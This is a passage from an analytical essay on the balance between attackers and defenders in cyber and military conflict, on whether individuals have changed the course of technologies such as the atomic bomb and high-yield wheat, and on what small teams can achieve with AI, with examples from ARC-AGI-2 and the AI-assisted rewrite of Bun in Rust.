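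This arithmetic would no longer hold if the defender could saturate the air with so many interceptors that no missile could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation plausible but far from certain in that case. Their argument covers only drones that fight other drones, and guns or other defences might scale differently.

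### When flaws keep arriving

The zero-day model does not match real software closely. It assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that searching finds flaws at a steady rate until none remain. The first two assumptions matter more than the third, since Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns to searching do not change the basic pattern.

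If both sides use similar tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, both work down the same list from the easiest flaw to the hardest. An attacker with four units of effort would then get no zero-days, instead of two, against a defender with five. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more than human searchers do, so they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. An attacker who knew where the defender had not looked could do better than the formula predicts.

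The model also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Suppose both sides find all ten flaws, but the defender has installed fixes for only eight when the attack comes. The attacker has no zero-days, since the defender knows about every flaw, but can still use the two that remain unfixed. Searching more would not help the defender.

New flaws are harder to fit into the formula. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long run favours defence if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race directly by treating open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The defender can patch only a limited number at a time, while attacks increase in proportion to the number of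 open flaws.

In one example, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. A defender who can patch 100 in that time suffers about 6.8 successful exploits, and one who can patch 200 suffers 0.29. Defenders with spare patching capacity can therefore keep successful exploits close to zero even when new flaws keep arriving.

To study AI, Yun and colleagues use a weaker defender, who can patch only half of the new flaws, and suppose that AI makes things happen four times as fast:

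| Who speeds up | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

When both sides speed up, the number of new flaws quadruples and attackers exploit the same 41% of them as before, so exploits quadruple too. When only the attackers speed up, they exploit 66% of the new flaws, and exploits rise to 6.4 times the original level.

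These numbers are illustrative. New flaws also quadruple in the attackers-only case, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of faster attacks. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If five flaws arrive and the defender can patch only 2.5, attackers must eventually exploit the other 2.5, or the queue would grow forever. The exploits in the three cases would then be at least 2.5, 10 and 17.5. The cases stay in the same order, but most of the extra harm comes from new flaws that nobody has the capacity to patch. If only five flaws arrived, faster attackers would exploit them sooner but would not exploit many more.

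Yun and colleagues have better evidence about slow patching. They studied more than 4,400 flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. Very long waits for a fix were much more common than a standard model of random waiting times would predict. The data cover only the time until a project fixed its own code, after which users still had to install the new version. This is a reason to doubt that better discovery tools will help defenders quickly, whatever their long-run effect.

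### Has the balance ever changed much?

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that history gives little support to predictions of a large shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor become dominant. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per person varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. They were about as high in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

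Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers usually have something to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore leave the balance of power much as it was, since each rival both attacks and defends. He still expects AI to change a great deal, but more as the industrial revolution did than by letting small terrorist groups destroy whole countries. He thinks anyone who predicts otherwise needs strong evidence.

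*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, argues that his longest data series, worldwide deaths in war, does not measure the balance between particular opponents. Theorists also expect wars to be more frequent when attack is easy and longer when defence is easy. Either could kill more people, so deaths could stay flat even if the balance shifted greatly in both directions.

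Higher spending on defence can also hide a shift towards attackers. If defenders spend more whenever attacks get cheaper, deaths may stay the same while the cost of preventing them rises. Tabarrok reports that the American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers proportionate to the growth of the economy and of the internet's share of it. This suggests that defence did not become ruinously expensive for the American military, but it is much weaker evidence about the costs facing a small hospital. Even specialists know little about offensive hacking, because governments keep most of it secret.

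The reply proposes territory as a better measure, since easy conquest should leave fewer, larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less. Better roads and government must explain some of this large change. Ben Stewart, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, adds that castles favoured defence until cannon made them obsolete, but he agrees with Tabarrok that such shifts may have little effect on the frequency or intensity of large wars.

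Extremes can also worsen while the average stays flat. According to the reply, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did. One reader suggests instead that wars came to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the population, but it barely affects global figures. The trend may therefore reflect larger alliances as well as deadlier weapons.

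For small actors, the weak point in Tabarrok's argument is the claim that attackers must also defend themselves. Wei Dai, another commenter, observes that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to protect. A third commenter, Marcel D, notes that rapid-fire guns and explosives have sharply increased the number of people one attacker can kill, and that this could happen even if the balance between states stayed the same. Past restraint offers little reassurance when few people have had the means to cause such harm. The writer Gwern points out that perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider building the most destructive nuclear weapons, so their decision not to is a very small sample.

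Speed may also matter in a way not seen with past technologies. Another commenter, finm, suggests that faster technology could favour attackers even when both sides have it, if some part of defence, such as human approval, takes a fixed time. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to exploit a flaw, and a defender needs ten days to write a fix and ten more to get it approved. The defender finishes ten days earlier. If AI makes everything except approval ten times faster, the attacker needs three days and the defender needs 11. Finm is not sure that this will happen, and a defender who can automate approval will avoid the problem.

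Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to distrust predictions of collapse based only on a weapon becoming cheaper. It is much weaker evidence that the balance between attackers and defenders has stayed the same, and it is almost no guide to what a few people could do with a technology that only governments have had so far.

### When easier attack leaves states better off

Even a clear shift towards offence does not necessarily make states worse off. In the model by Bressler and colleagues, states' welfare first falls as attack gets easier, then rises. It falls because deterrence requires more and more weapons, which leaves less money for everything else. Eventually, attacking becomes more attractive than maintaining an expensive peace.

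Once states are fighting, a further shift towards offence can make war cheaper. Extra troops are most useful when attack and defence are equally easy. If striking first nearly guarantees victory, a larger army adds little, so states build smaller ones. Wars also end sooner. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which has this chance of ending in stalemate:

chance of stalemate = 1 ÷ (m + 1)

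Here m is the offensive advantage, and a value of 1 favours neither side. At that value, half of all operations end in stalemate, and the average war takes two operations. The average war takes 1.1 operations if offence has a ten-to-one advantage, and 11 if defence does.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both effects. In 1805 he marched 210,000 men into Austria and occupied Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was larger and poorer, which made it harder to attack. He spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men for that invasion, but lost most of them. The model leaves out other differences between the three campaigns, such as the Russian winter.

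In the model, the winner of a war has no rival left and can stop paying for weapons. A decisive war can therefore leave the two states better off on average than a permanent armed peace, even though one of them ceases to exist. Bressler and colleagues give the example of China's Warring States period, more than two centuries of conflict that ended when Qin conquered the other states in nine years. They add that states would do better still to unite voluntarily, but often cannot trust each other enough to do so.

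The result depends on the losses from war being fairly small. If states would lose more than they gained even from a certain victory, neither attacks, however easy attack is. Two nuclear powers that can each retaliate after a first strike may be in this position. The model also assumes that the two states are identical and know how strong offence is. Real leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Germany's did when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's did when they invaded Iran in 1980. Bressler and colleagues advise caution, and the 2024 version of their paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it.

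It is also unsettled how the balance between attacker and defender affects the likelihood of war. In his 1997 draft *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, political scientist James Fearon complained that attempts to test whether offensive advantages cause war lagged behind the theory. He also argued that when attacking on land is easy, cautious leaders might be less willing to start wars because the outcome is harder to predict.

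These results should not reassure the victims of small attackers. In the model, states gain from easier attack largely because wars become short and the winner no longer has a rival. A hospital that defeats one gang of hackers still has to patch its computers against the others.

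## Have individuals and small groups changed the course of technology before AI?

Individuals and small groups have changed the course of several technologies, though they have more often affected when a technology arrived, who controlled it or how safely people used it than whether it arrived at all. People who credit individuals point to the physicist whose letter started an atomic programme, or the foundation whose plant breeder helped to feed Asia. Sceptics reply that competition and accumulated knowledge would have produced much the same result without them.

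The early telephone gives some support to both views. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar device the same day. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention, and its legal fight with Bell's company ended in Bell's favour in 1879, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. Without Bell, people would have had telephones at about the same time, but a different company would probably have controlled them.

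### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) quotes some of their examples, which run from 1420 to 1901. Five people claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

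In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He adds that Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had already noticed this, so the idea had itself been discovered repeatedly. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a bolder claim from his earlier work, that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people make them independently, and only those made once need a special explanation.

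One of Merton's examples is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries, which suggests that they did not depend on him. But rediscovery sometimes took decades. Cavendish had found what is now called Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827.

Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these show only that several people can have the same idea, since they weren't drawn from a full survey of ideas. Merton's bolder claim is also hard to test. Rivals usually stop once one person publishes, so a discovery made once may be one that others were about to make. Independent inventions are even harder to count, because several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but usually not for an invention, as the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge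 points out. The official history of a technology may therefore leave out many near ties.

The first person to make a discovery brings it forward by more time when fewer others are close to making it. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance per year of making the same discovery. With five rivals, removing the first discoverer delays the discovery by about two and a half years on average. With one rival, the average delay is ten years, and with none, the discovery never happens.

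### When competition pushes back

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that when people try to change the course of history, the rest of the system may cancel out their efforts. In his view, societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to outcompete those that refuse it, so the societies that refuse must eventually adopt it or lose.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers had restricted technology for centuries. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived in Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships and forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan had begun a desperate effort to catch up. He also points to the German and Japanese economies, which returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of the Second World War, and to the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

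He thinks technologies have a window in which someone is likely to develop them. The main method for training neural networks, the basis of modern AI, existed long before computers were cheap enough to make it very useful. If nobody had thought of it by then, any doctoral student could have experimented on cheap computers, and eventually one would have found it. For similar reasons, he suspects people exaggerate how often an early choice locks in an inferior technology.

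Historians and sociologists who study inventions closely tend to disagree with this picture. They find dead ends, rival designs and inventors who did not know what they were making, and they argue that the bicycle was not bound to take its present form. Both sides can be right, since a century-long trend leaves plenty of room for individual choices within a decade. Japan's experience also shows how long a restriction can last when no rival is near enough to exploit it.

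Dafoe himself believes people can influence who develops a technology and its first uses, and he wants them to put their effort where the system will not cancel it out. His argument implies strong resistance to anyone who asks an army or a company to give up an advantage, but it gives much less reason to expect resistance to a cheap safeguard that takes no advantage away from anyone.

### When leaders and star scientists die

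If individuals make no difference, little should change when an important one suddenly dies. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested this on 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They included only natural deaths and accidents, because a country's troubles may lead to an assassination. They compared each country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

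Growth changed more than usual around these deaths, with a variance 31% higher. On average it neither rose nor fell, because some countries lost a good leader and others lost a bad one. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the extra variation disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it. They calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make an economy about 16% larger after a decade.

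The whole effect seems to come from autocrats, for whom the estimate rises to 2.1 points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the leader's power. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died, though the country's civil war makes it hard to know how much of this he caused.

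Good evidence that leaders matter does not show which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' effects on economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Claims about famous inventors face the same problem. Individuals may matter a great deal in general even if nobody can measure what any particular one achieved.

The study is strong evidence that individuals sometimes change large outcomes, although it concerns economic growth rather than technology, and a dictator who commands a whole state is not a small actor in the usual sense. It also suggests that a person matters most where few others can overrule them. Someone in a competitive industry may be closer to a democratic leader than to an autocrat, because rivals can do what that person refuses to do.

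Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, applied a similar test to research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They then compared 3,076 small research fields where these scientists had worked against about 31,000 similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived. They excluded the eminent scientists' own papers, so the results show only how other researchers reacted.

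After a star scientist died, papers in the field by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

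Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. But fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to money or publication.

This result partly supports both sides of the debate. The amount of research recovered easily from the loss of a leading scientist, much as Merton would expect, but its direction changed. One person had affected which ideas a field pursued, partly by discouraging others. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. An entire technology differs from a life-science field of about 76 papers at least as much as those fields do.

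### Small teams and large teams

Another way to look for leverage is to ask whether small groups do a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a study that *Nature* published in 2019, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a *disruption index*, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the research it built on, or alongside it:

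D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means the paper has completely replaced its predecessors in later citations, and −1 means every later paper counted cites it alongside them.

An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Small and large teams study different subjects, which explains part of the difference in disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared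 the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for each paper's topic.

They also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe projects, or small teams may have felt bound to do what they had promised. Small grants may therefore not be a reliable way to fund disruptive work.

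In October 2026, Huang and Xie seriously challenged the main result in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026). They argue that the result comes from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list lowers the index even if the research is the same. Suppose a paper has five references and ten later papers cite it. Two of the ten also cite one of its references, and 20 other papers cite only the references, so the index is (8 − 2) ÷ 30, or 0.2. If the paper had listed 30 references, perhaps six of the ten would also have cited one of them, and 120 other papers would have cited only the references. The index would then be (4 − 6) ÷ 130, or about −0.02.

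Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or with no time limit. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. This index also gave large teams higher scores, and it was better than the old one at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers, which had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

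Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They point out that a reference cannot produce a negative score on the new index if it has fewer than half as many citations as the paper citing it. Most papers cite many little-cited works, which raises the average. One Nobel-winning paper confirmed in sodium a state of matter that others had just produced in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old index, as expected for work that extends an earlier result, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index rates as developing earlier work, the new one rates 106 as disruptive.

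The objection to the new index is good, but it does not explain why the result on the old index also reversed once Huang and Xie had equalised the reference lists. Lin and colleagues report that, among papers with the same number of references, teams are more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas, though this is not quite evidence that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work. An earlier defence, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), argues that the full effect of small teams takes a decade or more to appear, but Huang and Xie found the reversal over long periods too.

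For now, the claim that small teams are more disruptive in science is not reliable. Huang and Xie studied only scientific papers, so they did not test the results for patents and software, which are closer to technology. Even for patents and software, the index measures only how others cite or reuse a piece of work. It does not show whether the work made a technology safer or whether someone else would soon have done it.

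### The atomic bomb

Case histories are better suited to judging whether one person changed a particular technology. The useful questions are what the effort cost, what it changed, who else was close to the same result and how many years it gained. The years gained can only be estimated roughly.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, he borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, which he and Walter Zinn used to show that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for research. The American programme eventually cost about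 $2 billion, so Szilard's leverage was very large if the letter caused it.

But others were very close. A team in Paris found the extra neutrons at about the same time and published the result, although Szilard had asked them not to. Two Hamburg chemists told the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive in April 1939, four months before Einstein signed the letter. Roosevelt's committee also moved slowly. The programme grew quickly only after British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical and sent their report to Washington in 1941. Their work began with calculations that two refugee physicists in Birmingham made independently of Szilard's letter.

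The letter may therefore have brought the American bomb forward by a few months or a year, or possibly not at all. Even a few months could have mattered, because the first test was in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August. If the bomb had taken six months longer, the war might have ended before anyone could use it.

Szilard may also have slowed Germany's nuclear programme. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got discouraging results and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because Germany gave its programme far fewer resources than America did.

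### Wheat

In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a programme to improve Mexico's crops. Norman Borlaug joined the following year and wanted to grow two generations of wheat a year by carrying seed between the north-western lowlands and the highlands near Mexico City. His superior objected, and Borlaug got his way only after offering to resign. His method roughly halved the time needed to breed a new variety. It also favoured plants that could grow in different climates and day lengths, so the varieties were later useful abroad.

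Borlaug then used a short-stemmed Japanese wheat to breed plants that could carry heavy grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The breeding had required a small scientific staff and some field stations for about two decades, which cost little compared with the value of millions of extra tonnes of wheat a year. However, the harvest also depended on irrigation, fertiliser and guaranteed prices, which cost farmers and governments far more.

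Other breeders were also developing short-stemmed cereals. Borlaug got the Japanese genes through Orville Vogel in Washington State, who released his own short-stemmed wheat in 1961, a year before the first Mexican varieties. Breeders in southern China had released a short-stemmed rice in 1959. Somebody would surely have brought short-stemmed cereals to India eventually. But Vogel's variety was a winter wheat for the north-western United States, and adapting it to India would have taken years.

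Borlaug plausibly raised crop yields five to ten years sooner than others would have. The popular claim that he saved a billion lives implies a much larger effect, and makes sense only if nobody else would ever have raised yields. But India had just suffered two severe droughts and depended heavily on American grain, so getting higher yields five years sooner could have saved a great many lives.

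### The ozone layer

In 1973 Mario Molina joined Sherwood Rowland's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, and began to study what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. He and Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

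ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published the theory in 1974, and developing it had taken little more than their time.

Two other American scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they were considering chlorine from rockets and volcanoes. James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. If Molina and Rowland had not connected the two findings, somebody else probably would have within a year or two. They also campaigned publicly for a ban, and their campaigning may have been harder to replace than their chemistry. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

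The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs worldwide in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had used measurements begun in the 1950s for other reasons, so they would probably have found the hole without Molina and Rowland's work. But governments would not have had a decade of research already pointing to CFCs, and might have needed several more years to agree. Since CFCs stay in the air for decades, the extra emissions would have done lasting damage.

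The resistance that Dafoe describes was fairly weak in this case. Chemical companies fought the theory at first, but they could sell substitutes, and American companies preferred a treaty that restricted their foreign competitors too over a law that restricted only them.

### Soviet weapons

As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had long-range nuclear weapons in four of its republics. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had supported a Harvard study of the danger, led by the physicist and defence scholar Ashton Carter. In November, Carnegie's president brought Carter and other researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter briefed a larger group of senators two days later. Within a week of the first meeting, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

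The Nunn-Lugar programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. The research cost very little by comparison, but Carnegie cannot take credit for everything the public money achieved, because the Pentagon would otherwise have spent that money on something else.

Nunn was already looking for a way to help the Soviet Union. Earlier that autumn, he and Representative Les Aspin had proposed $1 billion of aid, but they dropped the idea when colleagues objected. The researchers helped justify a smaller, narrower programme that sceptical senators could support. Even without them, Congress might well have passed something similar in 1992, when it approved a broader package of aid for the former Soviet republics.

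A gain of about a year is therefore a reasonable guess. The Soviet Union ceased to exist a month after the vote, so that year was probably dangerous. But the Pentagon spent the money slowly at first, and Russia had brought home the short-range weapons from the other republics by mid-1992, largely on its own.

Szilard and Borlaug may have changed when a technology arrived, and the ozone scientists and Carnegie's researchers changed how soon the world had safeguards, but none of the four efforts clearly determined whether a technology would exist. The timing of a safeguard can decide whether a disaster happens. For example, if someone had stolen a warhead in 1992, a law passed in 1993 would have come too late.

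### The attempts that failed

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often such efforts work. The error of learning only from successes is called *survivorship bias*. Suppose a foundation makes 1,000 grants of $1 million each. Ten do $500 million of good apiece, and the rest do none. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that grants return 500 times their cost, but the whole programme returned five times its cost. If half of the successes would have happened anyway, the programme returned only two and a half times its cost.

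Szilard's own career includes many failures. He spent years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and in December 1938, just before the news about uranium broke, he was ready to abandon his patent on the idea. In March 1945, worried about how the United States would use the bomb, he got Einstein to sign another letter to Roosevelt, who died before he could act on it. That July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving Japan a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman. His methods were much the same as before, but he was now asking a government to hold back a weapon rather than build one before its enemy did.

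Failure may be normal in this kind of work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of Wu's co-authors, says that most projects will fail or make little difference to their field. He advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely unconnected efforts. This makes sense only if the rare successes are large enough to make up for the rest, and a funder can't know that without counting the failures.

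The statistical studies differ in how well they avoid selecting for success. Jones and Olken chose leaders by how they died, so their sample includes mediocre and disastrous leaders as well as great ones. Azoulay and colleagues studied only scientists who were already eminent, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary researchers. Wu and colleagues excluded uncited papers, about a third of the total, and their data never included projects that produced no paper. Small teams could therefore be less promising at the outset even if the ones that succeed are more disruptive.

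Survivorship bias can also hide successes, especially in safety. People remember a treaty or a new crop but rarely notice an accident that did not happen. If somebody had paid for a second XZ Utils maintainer in 2021 and "Jia Tan" had never gained access, hardly anyone would have heard of that success.

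## What can a small team or a small budget change in AI today?

Small teams in AI can still produce results that lead the field, but they now usually rely on a model that a large company trained. Two of the most influential papers in modern AI came from small teams that trained their own models. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that took about a week to train on two graphics cards made for gaming. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's large language models. Their biggest model took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

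Somebody else would probably have developed AlexNet and the transformer before long, as with many earlier inventions. A Swiss group had already won smaller contests with networks like AlexNet, and the transformer's main component had existed for about three years. Both results were cheap to produce, so other small teams could check and extend them. Training a leading model now costs far more than a small team can raise.

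### A record that lasted nine days

On 3 February 2026 Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver works out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9%, against 54.2% for the next-best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Nine days later Google reported a score of 84.6%.

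Land's system has commercial models attempt each puzzle up to 29 times. The models get the grids as text in some attempts and as pictures in others, and in some they write a program that turns one grid into the other. The variety helps because the most common answer to the hardest puzzles is often wrong. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each one gets all the attempts, with their reasoning, and picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one.

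Land's run on the official test of 120 puzzles cost $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 in total, not counting the months Land spent on development. GPT-5.2 on its own scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so Land gained 20 percentage points for about 20 times the price.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging, while Google's Gemini 3 made seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made one. On a public set of puzzles, the judges got only seven more answers right, out of 167, than a majority vote would have. Land depended on OpenAI's service as well as its model. In his own test on the public puzzles, 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed. In the official test, a privacy setting disabled the tools that let the model run and correct its own programs. But his design clearly added something, because no laboratory had a verified score close to his with the same models.

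Land expected stronger models to narrow the gap, and wrote that new releases had already begun to do so at a fraction of the cost. His system raised the best verified score by 18.7 points for nine days, or for about two months counting from the day he submitted it. His published code and detailed list of failed ideas may have a longer-lasting effect by saving other researchers time, though nobody has measured how much.

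### One engineer and a million lines of code

Before AI could help him, Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in about a year in a cramped flat in Oakland. People now download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

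Programmers manage memory themselves in Zig, and their mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that translating them by hand would take three engineers about a year, even if they already knew the code.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults, with access only to the changes and not to the first copy's reasoning. An early attempt went wrong within minutes because the copies interfered with each other's work, so he had the instructions changed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from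 Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* reports that the translation took about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Sumner merged the new version, which added more than a million lines, once it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that this checking was enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why anyone should rely on tests to check a million new lines of code when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. He also argues that Bun could have removed those bugs by spending more engineering time on them, as other Zig projects do.

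Kelley is right that passing the tests does not show that the new code is free of bugs. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. But the tests were mainly meant to show that the new program behaved like the old one. Rust's compiler separately checks for memory errors, though it cannot fully check the roughly 4% of the code that Sumner's team marked as "unsafe". Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Sumner works for the company that sells Claude and Kelley's language lost a prominent user. Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already running the new version.

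The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a translation. Without Claude, they would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Using Claude therefore made Bun more reliable but did not save three engineers' salaries for a year, and the added reliability may be worth more or less than those salaries.

Sumner depended on a large laboratory even more than Land did. He worked for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, whereas Land could choose among three companies' models. The port shows what one engineer inside a laboratory could do in May 2026, but an outsider would have had to wait for the model to go on sale and then pay $165,000.

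### More code than users

Bun already had millions of users, so a better version could help them immediately. Most software developers have to find users first. In results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team finishes only 1.8 times as much work, because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. Even if the team releases more programs, people have limited time to try them. A small team may produce far more than it used to without changing much outside the team, especially if its competitors have the same tools.

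### Cheaper training helps large companies too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper AI does not necessarily let small actors catch up. They write the performance of a model as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it:

performance = f(investment)

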